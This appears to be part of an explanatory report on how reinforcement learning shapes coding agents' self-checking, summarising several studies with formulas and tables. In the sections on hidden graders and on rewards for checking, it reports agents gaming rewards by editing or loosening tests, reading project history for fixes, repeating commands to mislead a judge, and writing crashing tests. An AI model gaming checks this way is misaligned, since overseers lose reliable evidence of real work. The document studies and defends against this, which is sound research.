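| After the last batch | A script compares all 200 prices with the saved ones and returns only the exceptions | The model gets one line if everything is right, instead of 200 prices |
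| Before sending the email | The agent compares the price list with the stored prices and checks the recipients | It can't recall the email |

The agent doesn't read back batches two to nine unless something looks wrong. If the first batch was right, the same calculation will probably be right for the others, and the script will catch most exceptions before any customer sees the new price list. If the shop's website shows new prices immediately, a customer could order at a wrong price before the script runs, so the agent should run it after every batch.

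## What outcome-based reinforcement learning does to the habit

Training, like prompts and harnesses, influences when an agent checks its work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. Coding agents often train on an outcome reward, which scores only the final result. The agent gets no separate credit for rereading a file or running a test, so training changes how often it does these checks only through their association with high scores.

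### How the reward reaches a check

A common form of this training works as follows:

1. The model attempts the same task several times, for instance eight.
2. A grading program gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 if the finished code passes a set of tests and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The training procedure compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It makes everything the model wrote in an above-average run more likely, and everything it wrote in a below-average run less likely. Text that the tools returned doesn't count.

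Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, calculate the comparison in step 3, called the group-relative advantage, as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (std(r₁, …, r_G) + δ),

where rᵢ is the reward of run i, r̄ is the average reward of the G runs, std is their standard deviation, and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a model attempts the shop's shipping change eight times and succeeds twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each successful run has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failed run about −0.6. If one successful run tested a €50 order and found the faulty `total > 50`, training makes that test more likely, along with everything else in the run, including any pointless second look at a file that hadn't changed.

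Over many groups, the effects of training on a useless check cancel out if the check is equally common in successful and failed runs. But if it is more common in successful runs, training can reinforce it even though it didn't help them succeed. Suppose four of eight runs succeed, so each successful run has an advantage of +1 and each failed run has −1. If three successful runs and one failed run include the check, the total is 3 − 1 = +2, and the check becomes more likely. This could happen regularly with a final check of the finished work, because a run that goes badly may reach its step limit before the agent gets that far.

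Training can also make a useful check less likely. If a test exposes a real error but the agent can't repair it, the run fails and the test receives the run's negative advantage.

If all the runs in a group succeed, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the group, however well or badly it checked. The same is true if all the runs fail. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, give the probability of such a group as

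qᴳ + (1 − q)ᴳ,

where q is the chance that a single run succeeds. With eight runs, this comes to 43% for a task the model solves 10% of the time and 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. The formula is symmetrical, so it also gives 66% for a task the model solves 95% of the time.

Developers therefore look for tasks of medium difficulty. Du and colleagues had another model try each task in a large collection four times. It failed every attempt on 72.7% of the tasks and solved 13.4% on all four attempts, and they kept the tasks it solved one to three times. Even so, in one of their training runs, the share of groups in which all attempts earned the same reward rose from 44.7% to 51.4%, mainly because, as the model improved, there were more tasks it solved on every attempt.

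Tasks of medium difficulty are also the ones where checking tends to improve the result, so an agent may learn the habit on them and carry it over to easy tasks. That might be one reason agents run so many tests on routine bug fixes.

### When training favours checking

A simplified model shows when an outcome reward should favour a check. Let q be the chance that the agent's first solution is correct, d the chance that a check detects an error, and m the chance that the agent then repairs it. Checking turns a failure into a success only if the first solution is wrong, the check detects the error and the repair works, so

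gain = (1 − q) × d × m.

Luo and colleagues measured average rates of about 61% for detection and 49% for repair in terminal agents. The last column of the table subtracts a length penalty of 0.02, which a developer might impose to discourage the extra steps that a check takes.

| First solution correct | Gain from checking | Gain after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 0.21 | +0.19 |
| 70% | 0.09 | +0.07 |
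| 90% | 0.03 | +0.01 |
| 95% | 0.015 | −0.005 |

With these rates, checking lowers the expected reward once the first solution is correct more than about 93% of the time. The same penalty therefore discourages checking on easy tasks but hardly matters on hard ones. The gain from checking also shrinks as training makes the model better at its tasks.

The penalty can have a much stronger effect than the table suggests when all the runs in a group succeed. Suppose the agent checked its work in four of eight successful runs. With the penalty, those four get a reward of 0.98 and the others get 1.00. The standard deviation is only 0.01, so dividing by it gives advantages of −1 and +1, the same as for failed and successful runs in a group where half the runs fail. The model therefore learns to skip the check, whereas it would have learned nothing from this group without the penalty.

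Some developers leave out the division. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a coding agent without it, and with that paper's settings the advantages in this example would be only −0.01 and +0.01.

False alarms reduce the gain further. They affected about 10% of correct solutions in Luo's study. At that rate, checking lowers the success rate even without a penalty if the first solution is correct 95% of the time and the agent ruins correct work after more than about one in six false alarms.

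In the model, checking is a single choice and the same rates apply to every task. But training can change how well an agent detects and repairs errors, and errors may be harder to find in hard tasks. None of the studies discussed here isolates the effect of a length penalty, so the change of sign is a prediction.

A limit on the length of a run can act as a penalty on checking. In Du's experiments, a run that reaches the limit keeps the result the grading program gives it, so an agent that checks until it runs out of steps may fail and become less likely to check that much again. Mehta and colleagues remove that pressure by leaving runs that exceed a length limit out of the training update.

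### Coding agents that checked more after training

Du and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a medium-sized open model, on 2,699 software tasks. The reward was 1 if the finished code passed the task's tests and 0 otherwise. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 64.0% to 70.4% with the OpenHands harness. A script then searched for signs of checking in 420 runs from the start of training and 420 from the end.

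| Behaviour | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Reread a file it had edited | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Ran the test suite | 85.0% | 93.6% |
| Reproduced the failure before editing | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| Solved the task after a command had failed (share of runs with a failed command) | 63.9% | 66.8% |

Rereading became almost universal, although the agent was not directly rewarded for it. This fits the simplified model, since there was no length penalty and the agent still failed often enough to make checks worthwhile.

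These figures measure the amount of checking, not its quality. The script would count a reread that missed an obvious mistake, or a test run whose failures the agent ignored. The agent still rarely reproduced the failure before editing. It also recovered from failed commands only slightly more often, so training apparently improved its repairs less than it increased its checking.

The agent also opened about twice as many files before its first edit (6.9 instead of 3.5), and the average run grew from 46.6 turns to 83.1. Longer runs offer more chances to reread a file, so part of the increase in rereading may come from length. The agent's higher success rate can't be attributed to checking, because the agent had also read more of the project before editing.

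Some of the extra steps were unproductive. In tests on SWE-bench Verified, the share of attempts in which the agent used up its budget while repeating itself rose from 1.6% to 5.4%. The share in which it edited the right file but didn't fix the bug fell from 26.2% to 21.8%. Better checking could explain that fall, but so could better first attempts at a fix.

The researchers trained once with each harness, so the size of these changes is uncertain. Testing also became more common when the model trained with Claude Code, where runs grew much less, from about 41,000 tokens to 51,000. This suggests that the trend toward more testing isn't specific to one harness.

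Ye and colleagues found a smaller increase with a different kind of task. They removed working features from open-source projects and asked the model MiMo-V2.5 to write them again. The model attempted each of 5,545 tasks 32 times, and the reward was again 1 or 0. To measure checking, they counted the distinct commands the model used to test its work after its last edit. The average rose from 2.03 early in training to 2.53 later.

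This measure reflects the variety of checks, but it leaves out any check followed by another edit. That excludes the checks that found an error and prompted a repair, so the figures can't show whether the agent caught more of its mistakes.

The researchers also compared early and late versions of the agent on benchmarks that weren't part of its training.

| Benchmark | Different checks after the last edit | Turns per run |
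|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (bug fixes and features) | 0.80 → 0.96 | 37.3 → 50.1 |
| ProgramBench (whole programs) | 0.93 → 0.99 | 155.1 → 122.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 2.01 → 2.61 | 59.2 → 69.5 |

The habit of checking carried over to new tasks, but unevenly. The number of checks rose clearly only on Terminal-Bench. On ProgramBench it hardly changed, and the runs became shorter.

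On 200 further tasks that Ye and colleagues had kept out of training, the agent succeeded 4.2 percentage points more often in runs where it wrote and ran its own checks than in runs where it didn't (95% interval: 1.8 to 6.6). The comparison is between runs of the same task at the same stage of training, so differences in task difficulty can't explain the gap. But the checks may not have caused the higher success rate, because the agent may be more likely to write a final test when it is already close to a solution.

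### Better tests in fewer steps

Mehta and colleagues looked at quality. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a large open model, on 1,000 tasks in code repositories and 700 terminal tasks. Instead of 1 or 0, the reward was the share of required checks that the finished work passed. On repository tasks, it fell to zero if the agent broke any test of existing behaviour:

R = 1[all existing-behaviour tests pass] × (required checks passed / all required checks).

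A run that meets 3 of 12 requirements receives a reward of 0.25, so runs can differ in reward even if none finishes the task. A run that meets all 12 but breaks one old test receives a reward of 0, which gives the agent a strong reason to look for damage before it stops.

Training raised the model's score on all six benchmarks the researchers tried, including DeepSWE, where it rose from a published 31.0% to 43.4%. To find out what had changed, they read pairs of runs in which the original model failed a task and the trained model solved it. Both models tested often but chose different tests.

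In one task, default parameter values had to work for both anonymous functions, such as `func (a = 1)`, and named ones, such as `func f(a = 1)`. The original model implemented only the anonymous form and wrote tests only for that form, so its tests could not reveal that the named form was missing. The trained model first tried the named example from the request, then several other forms.

Another task required a program that solves equations in two dimensions, with no reference solution. The original model wrongly decided that the problem was one-dimensional, built a one-dimensional solver, and checked it against data it had made under the same assumption. The trained model instead chose a two-dimensional solution, worked out which input would produce it, and checked whether its program returned that solution. This check exposed an error before the model submitted its work. In a third task,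 the trained model had to write a decompression program without any compressed files to test it on, so it first wrote a compressor and checked that decompressing the output recovered the original data.

Hidden tests may explain why training favoured these checks. If an agent can't see the grader, it can best prepare by testing what the request asks for. Runs with well-chosen tests catch more errors and earn higher rewards, so training makes the agent more likely to repeat both the choice of test and the repair.

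The trained model's median run also fell from 150 steps to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. Du's agent had longer runs as it checked more, but better checking doesn't have to mean more steps. But the step counts cover all of an agent's work, so they don't show whether it ran fewer tests.

The examples are weaker evidence than the scores. The researchers concentrated on tasks that the model solved only after training, so its work was bound to look careful in these pairs. They didn't count well-chosen and badly chosen tests across all tasks, so the examples don't show whether its testing improved in general. They also didn't test separately whether the hidden tests or the form of the reward caused the change. The researchers work for Surge AI, the company that built the training tasks.

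### Database agents that stopped running queries

Training can also make an agent look less often. In *VERLTOOL*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) used the same software to train agents for several kinds of work. One agent turned questions into SQL, a language for querying databases, and could run a query and read the result before giving its final answer.

After several dozen training steps, the number of times it did so dropped rapidly. Jiang and colleagues explain that the model had gradually memorised what results to expect, so it had less need to run simple queries. Its score didn't get worse. The trained agent reached 83.9% on Spider, a standard set of database questions, compared with 73.4% for the original model without tools.

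In the simplified model, a query whose result the agent can already predict detects few errors, so d and the gain are both close to zero. On its own, this would make training favor neither running the query nor skipping it. But the number of queries fell, so running them may also have carried a small risk, such as making a badly formed call or using up the allowed turns. The study doesn't separate these causes.

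Skipping a query makes sense only while the agent's prediction of the result is correct. A benchmark's database normally stays the same between attempts, but the shop's database changes with every order. An agent that had learned to predict results might confidently report out-of-date stock levels, and its benchmark score would not reveal the error. Testing the trained agent on databases with altered contents would show whether memorisation is the right explanation and how much harm it does.

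Jiang's web search agent, by contrast, used its tool much more as training continued. The model needed the search results to answer the questions, and it couldn't easily memorise them because they were long and varied. An agent that inspected images stopped using tools within a few training steps unless the researchers added a more elaborate reward.

These figures are indirect evidence about read-backs, because they count tool calls, many of which gather information instead of checking an action. They do show that an outcome reward has no fixed effect on how often an agent looks. An agent keeps using a tool when the results help it succeed and may drop it when they don't.

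A fall in tool use can also mean that training has broken down. Du and colleagues describe a run with another model in which the average number of turns fell from 18.9 to about one. The model had begun writing its shell commands as ordinary text instead of sending them to the tool, so nothing ran. Its average reward fell from 0.35 to 0.05, whereas the database agent kept succeeding. A developer who sees checks disappear should therefore look at the success rate before interpreting the change.

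### A decline in judging one's own work

An agent can look as often as before and still become worse at interpreting what it finds. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) tested a related skill by asking models whether their own answers were correct. The researchers trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, each on one of five areas: mathematics, coding, science, instruction following, or agent tasks that required tools. They trained another copy on all five together. Each model then judged its own work both from the final answer alone and from the full reasoning behind it.

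| Reinforcement learning | Judging from the final answer | Judging from the full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| Mathematics only | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| Coding only | 73.9 | 77.5 |
| Agent tasks only | 77.1 | 91.1 |
| All five together | 73.9 | 58.1 |

The scores are averages over four benchmarks. Training on everything together made the model much better at solving problems but much worse at judging its reasoning. Its score for judging mathematics fell only from 91.8 to 86.2, while its score for judging whether the model had followed instructions fell from 72.3 to 27.5.

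*To Mix or To Merge* suggests that a model can mistake a stated plan for its execution. If its reasoning includes a plan to write exactly three bullet points, the model may accept the answer without counting them, much as an agent may accept "file edited" without reading the file. But this mistake may not explain the very low judging score for instructions. The model trained on all five subjects followed 93.5% of the instructions in that benchmark, so if the judging score is the share of correct verdicts, a score of 27.5 means that the model rejected most of the good answers.

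The model trained only on agent tasks improved, and it had the highest score for judging reasoning in all four benchmarks. The study attributes this to tool use, which requires a model to keep evaluating the results it gets back. That is encouraging for agents, but other differences between the training runs could also explain the result. For example, the model trained on all five subjects had 1,000 training steps, compared with 400 for the agent-only model.

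This study measured how well models judged their own answers, not how well they checked an environment. The models couldn't open a file or query a database to verify what they had written. The researchers asked them to judge, so the scores don't show whether they would have checked unprompted. Training also changed the answers, so those of the later models may have been harder to judge.

### Hidden and visible graders

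The coding agents in the studies by Du, Ye and Mehta couldn't see the tests that determined their reward. They could run the project's existing tests or write their own, but they had to work out what a correct solution should do. An agent in the shop also isn't given the correct answer to compare with its work.

If an agent can access the tests that grade it, training may reinforce a shortcut instead. Before they added safeguards, Du and colleagues found agents editing test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases and reading the project's history, which could reveal the fix, in 4.6% to 20.5%. Rewarding an agent after it loosens a test makes it more likely to do so again, just as rewarding it after a useful check makes it more likely to repeat the check. To prevent this, the researchers withheld the tests until the agent had finished, undid its changes to test files and hid the project's history.

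A visible grader can work if the agent can't cheat it. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VERIFIER-GROUNDED AGENTIC RL FOR PROVABLY CORRECT CODE*, trained agents to write programs and proofs that the programs are correct. While working, the agent could call the same proof checker that later determined most of its reward. The checker tests whether a program meets a formal specification for every possible input, so passing it is far stronger evidence of correctness than passing a few tests.

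The agent could still try to weaken the specification or make the checker assume what it should prove. A separate audit checked for both, and cheating received a lower reward than an honest but incomplete proof. The reward also dropped by 0.25 whenever the agent resubmitted an unchanged program. Unlike a penalty on every step, this discourages empty repetition without penalizing real checks.

On a benchmark of programs in the language Dafny, the original model produced a correct program and proof in 66.1% of cases. Rewarding only complete success in training raised this to 71.0%, while also giving credit for partly finished proofs raised it to 93.5%. Both trained agents could use the checker, so access to a reliable check wasn't enough for the larger gain. The reward also had to distinguish between failed attempts, because if every proof in a group fails and receives the same reward, the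 group provides no guidance.

The success rates don't show how often either agent called the checker, or whether either would devise a good check without one. The trained agents also improved in a programming language that wasn't part of their training, but they had a proof checker there too.

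## Training agents to check well

Outcome rewards often make coding agents check more, but there is little evidence that they make the checks better. Developers can instead reward the quality of a check, have the agent imitate a stronger agent's checks, or leave the agent unchanged and train a separate controller to decide when it should check.

### Rewarding tests that catch wrong fixes

A good test has to fail when the work is wrong, so an agent can learn to write one only if its training includes wrong work. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, created that wrong work on purpose. For each bug, their agent writes a fix and a test, and the training software then evaluates the test:

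1. It makes altered versions of the agent's fix. Some come from fixed rules, such as moving a boundary, and others from a separate model.
2. It runs the benchmark's hidden tests on each version and keeps only those that fail, so that a harmless change doesn't count as an error. It adds any failed fixes from the agent's other attempts at the same bug.
3. It runs the agent's test on each of these wrong fixes. A wrong fix counts as detected only if an assertion fails, not if the test crashes.

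The verification reward is

V = (wrong fixes detected / all wrong fixes) + 0.5 × 1[all detected] + h,

where h is −0.5 if the test accepts a wrong fix from the agent, −0.25 if it rejects a correct one, and 0 if its verdict is right.

Suppose the agent has correctly written the shop's free-shipping rule as `total >= 50`, and the software produces four wrong versions: `total > 50`, `total >= 60`, one that charges everybody for shipping and one that charges nobody. A test with a single €80 order catches only the version that charges everybody, so V is 0.25. A test with orders of €49.99 and €50.00 catches all four, so V is 1.5.

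A correct fix adds 3 to the total reward. The rest of the reward, including V and some smaller terms, can vary by at most 2.6, so a correct fix with a useless test always earns more than a wrong fix with a perfect one. Training also gives extra credit to the individual assertions that caught wrong fixes. Assertions that catch the same wrong fix share the credit, so the agent gains little by writing redundant assertions.

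The researchers measured the tests by their precision,

precision = TP / (TP + FP),

where TP is the number of correct fixes that the tests accept and FP is the number of wrong fixes that they accept. Precision is therefore the share of accepted fixes that are correct. The table shows results for Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on 270 bugs from SWE-bench Verified that the researchers had kept out of training. All three trained versions started from the same model, which had already learned from a selection of recorded runs, and had the same number of training attempts.

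| Reward | Bugs fixed at the first attempt | Precision of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Correct fixes only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Correct fixes and V | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| Correct fixes, V and credit for assertions | 43.0% | 41.7% |

Rewarding only correct fixes made the agent better at fixing bugs but hardly improved its tests. Most of the gain in precision came from V. Credit has to go to the right assertions, since shuffling it among them at random lowered precision to 31.5%.

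Even after the full training, more than half of the accepted fixes were wrong, mainly because only about one in ten of the fixes in the evaluation were correct, judging by the published rates. The trained agent's tests rejected 87.4% of wrong fixes and accepted 80.0% of correct ones, up from 73.0% and 72.0% before training. At these rates, if half of the fixes had been correct, 86% of the accepted fixes would have been correct after training, compared with 73% before.

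This training also changed the tests. Before it, the median test had no assertions, so it could usually fail only by crashing. Afterwards, the median test had 11 assertions and was nine lines shorter.

The gain in bugs fixed is less certain than the gain in precision, because the difference between 39.6% and 43.0% is about nine bugs out of 270. However, better tests helped in a separate comparison. When the researchers kept the original model's fixes and replaced only its tests with the trained agent's, the share of bugs fixed rose from 31.9% to 36.5%.

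The trained tests were best at catching the kinds of error used in training. They rejected 91% of fixes altered by the training rules, but 74% of wrong fixes that other systems had written in the ordinary way. Wrong fixes of the second kind are closer to what an agent would face in use, and the rejection rate for them was up from 62% before training. On SWE-bench Pro, precision rose only from 21.0% to 24.7%.

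Tao and colleagues use separate agents to write tests and repair code, and they reward tests in a similar way. A test's reward is zero unless it fails on the buggy code and passes on the reference fix. A test that does both receives 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0, depending on how well it separates correct fixes from wrong ones.

Their agent first learned by imitating 5,000 runs of a stronger model, which raised the share of its tests that met both conditions from 22.2% to 39.6%. Doubling the number of runs did not raise the share further, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 62.2%. Without the imitation stage, reinforcement learning made little progress, probably because the untrained agent wrote invalid tests so often that most of its attempts earned the same reward.

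The original repair agent fixed fewer bugs with the untrained writer's tests than without them, but the trained writer's tests raised the share it fixed from 61.2% to 64.1%.

### Imitating a stronger agent's checks

Distillation trains a weaker model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. Usually the teacher does the whole task and the student learns to imitate all of it. The student therefore learns to check the teacher's solutions, but when deployed it has to check its own, which contain different mistakes.

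Luo and colleagues, who had found that terminal agents' checks missed almost four in ten wrong solutions, designed Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation to avoid this mismatch. It works as follows:

1. The student works on a task until it has a complete solution, right or wrong.
2. The teacher takes over in the same terminal, with the student's full history. An extra instruction tells it to check the solution, repair any defect and check again.
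3. The task's official grader tests the result, and the researchers keep only the runs that pass.
4. They delete the extra instruction, so that the student learns to check without being told to.
5. They train the student to reproduce the teacher's part of the run. The student's own part stays in as context but doesn't count towards the training, so the student doesn't learn to repeat its mistakes.

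In symbols, training minimises

L = −E[Σ log π(aₜ | x, everything before t)], summed over t ≥ t_c,

where π is the student model, x is the task, aₜ is the teacher's action at step t, and t_c is the point at which the teacher takes over. If the student's solution was wrong, the run shows how to find and repair the error. If it was right, the run shows how to confirm that and stop.

Under its instructions, the teacher must take the conditions for success from the original request and ignore earlier claims that the task is complete. It must not work out expected results from the code it is testing or count evidence from before the last relevant edit. When a check fails, the teacher must first decide whether the work or the check is wrong.

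The researchers used GLM-5.2 as the teacher and three Qwen3.5 models as students. For comparison, they also trained each student on complete teacher runs of the same tasks, about 7,500 per student. The table gives the share of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

| Student | Benchmark | Original | Imitating whole runs | Imitating checks and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | TerminalBench 2.1 | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
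| Qwen3.5-27B | TerminalBench 2.1 | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | TerminalBench 2.1 | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | SWE-bench Verified | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

On TerminalBench, the new method raised scores by 9.74 to 16.85 percentage points over the original models, and by 4.49 to 8.61 points over imitating whole runs. The difference between the two methods was larger on SWE-bench Verified, which uses another harness and a kind of task absent from the training. Imitating whole runs lowered scores on that benchmark by 6.40 to 25.87 points. With the new method, the smallest student lost 2.20 points and the other two gained 2.20 and 4.27.

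Luo and colleagues also tested whether the starting solution has to be the student's own. They trained the 9B model on four sets of runs. The teacher did the checking in all four, but a different model wrote the solutions in each. The student reached 33.3% with its own solutions, about 31.5% with those of each of the other two Qwen models, and 29.2% with the teacher's. This order supports the idea behind the method, but some of the results varied by several points between runs, so chance could explain part of the differences.

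Better checking explains only part of the students' gains on TerminalBench, which averaged 12.7 points. About 7.2 points came from what they did after their first complete solution, and the other 5.5 came from better first solutions, even though the training covered only the teacher's checks and repairs. The 7.2 points combine finding errors with repairing them, so they don't show which improved more.

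The trained students took 12% to 36% fewer turns than the original models but wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as much text. They processed slightly to moderately fewer tokens in total, but they may not be cheaper to run, because new text usually costs far more than cached text.

### A controller that decides when to check

*HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small controller in the harness. At each step, the controller chooses one of seven actions: observe, retrieve, call a tool, draft, check, revise or submit. When it chooses to check, an adapter for that kind of task turns the choice into a step the agent can execute. The result then becomes part of the controller's input, along with earlier failures and the remaining budget, so the controller can choose to revise after a failed check.

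The controller learns from recorded runs. Each run gets a weight

w = exp((G − Ḡ) / β),

where G is the run's final score, Ḡ is the average score for the same task, and β determines how strongly the weights differ. The controller then learns to imitate the choices in the runs, with more weight on the better ones. As with the outcome rewards described earlier, it gets no credit for the check itself. The controller also can't discover a way of checking that none of the recorded runs contains.

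Yi and Song tested this on six kinds of task, with 180 runs each. Before training, one of the 1,080 runs included a check before the agent submitted its work. With the trained controller, 113 did (10.5%). The rate was highest in coding, at 17.8%.

Task success rose by an average of 2.8 points across the six kinds of task. It rose in five of them, including by 5.4 points in coding, but fell by 2.6 points in research questions, where the controller submitted too early much more often. However, this measure depends on how the researchers define "too early". With a looser threshold, the same research runs show a gain of 9.6 points.

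They also scored the quality of each finished task. The score rose by 10.0 points in coding, 18.2 in a retail service test and 13.2 in a database test, the last two based on public benchmarks. In the other five kinds of task, it changed by less than 3 points.

Checking probably explains only a small part of these gains. When the harness forced a check before every submission, the three scores that had risen most changed by at most half a point. In the retail test, the trained controller checked in only 17.2% of runs. Even if every one of those checks had turned a score of zero into full marks, the average would have risen by 17.2 points, not 18.2. The controller must have learned other useful things, such as when to gather more information. (The coding score also counts testing and checking among its criteria, though forcing a check didn't raise it.)

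A controller that learns to skip useless checks is still a sensible idea, and the trained VeriCUA judge learned something similar about when to inspect the environment. But HarnessMDP's evidence that agents changed how often they check is clearer than its evidence that checking helped.

### How a reward for checking can fail

Yi and Song prove that a fixed bonus for each check, the obvious way to encourage checking, can make the wrong behaviour earn the most reward. Suppose an agent has only one step, and submitting the work earns a reward of 1 while checking it earns 0. If the bonus for checking is more than 1, an agent that maximises its reward will check instead of submitting, and so fail the task.

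Even a bonus of 0.05 per check lets an agent get as much reward from running the same test 20 times as from solving a task worth 1. The bonus matters most when every attempt at a task fails, because the attempt with the most checks then gets the highest reward, even if none of those checks found anything.

*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes this problem in a reward for repeatedly fixing and retrying. A model judges whether the agent has done this, and the agent can mislead it by running the same test command several times. Fixed rules therefore give −1 to a step that only repeats a command or does nothing, and 0 to every other step. The agent can't gain reward by exploiting these rules because they never add any. The rules must still allow the agent to rerun a command after an edit, which is often the right check.

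Another solution is to reward progress instead of the check. Yi and Song show that a developer can safely add credit of the form

Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to each step, where Φ estimates how promising a state is and equals zero at the end of the run. Over a whole run, these terms cancel except for the value of the starting state, which the agent can't influence. The best behaviour therefore stays the same, and an empty check that leaves Φ unchanged earns nothing. Yi and Song didn't use such credit in their own experiments, and a poor estimate of Φ could still slow down learning.

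A bonus for passing checks creates a different incentive, which is to write tests that assert nothing or, if the agent can edit its tests, to loosen them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists changing the tests and fitting the code to visible tests among the ways a coding agent can earn a reward it doesn't deserve. Its remedy is a monitor that looks for such patterns during training and lowers the reward for the text involved.

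Freezing the test prevents the agent from loosening it, but the test can still be wrong. Tao and colleagues measured the effect of wrong tests by training their repair agent once with a reward that depended partly on passing an official test, and once with a reward that depended partly on passing a test generated by a model. A wrong fix that passed the generated test earned 0.2, more than the 0.1 earned by a correct fix that failed it. The agent trained on official tests later fixed 72.6% of bugs, and the one trained on generated tests fixed 70.9%. The loss is small, perhaps because a fix also had to pass the hidden tests to earn the full reward.

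Rewarding agents for tests that fail on wrong work has its own loophole, since a test that always crashes "detects" every wrong fix. Mohsin and colleagues measured the effects of allowing this loophole in the reward and of two other changes.

| Change to the reward | Bugs fixed at the first attempt | Precision of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (the full reward) | 43.0% | 41.7% |
| Crashes count as detections | 39.6% | 33.0% |
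| Wrong fixes come only from fixed rules | 40.4% | 35.0% |
| A correct fix counts for less | 38.9% | 43.2% |

When the reward gave credit for crashes, agents fixed no more bugs than when it rewarded correct fixes alone. To close this loophole, the full reward gives no credit for crashes and subtracts points when a test rejects a correct fix. It also gives no credit for verification when there are no wrong fixes to detect.

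The third row shows that a perfect score in training may mean only that the errors were too easy to find. When all the wrong fixes came from fixed rules, the agent learned to catch every one in 100% of training cases, but its tests caught only 66% of a fresh set. When a strong model produced harder wrong fixes, the agent caught every one in 88% of training cases, and its tests caught 85% of the fresh set.

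In the last row, the agent's tests became slightly more precise, but its fixes became worse. A developer who compared the four versions only by the quality of their checks would have chosen this one, although it solved the fewest bugs.

The full reward gives assertions extra credit based only on the wrong fixes they catch, so an assertion can earn it even if it would also reject a valid fix that solves the problem differently. When the researchers subtracted credit for such rejections in one experiment, the share of valid alternatives that the tests accepted rose from 78% to 84%, and the tests rejected as many wrong fixes as before.
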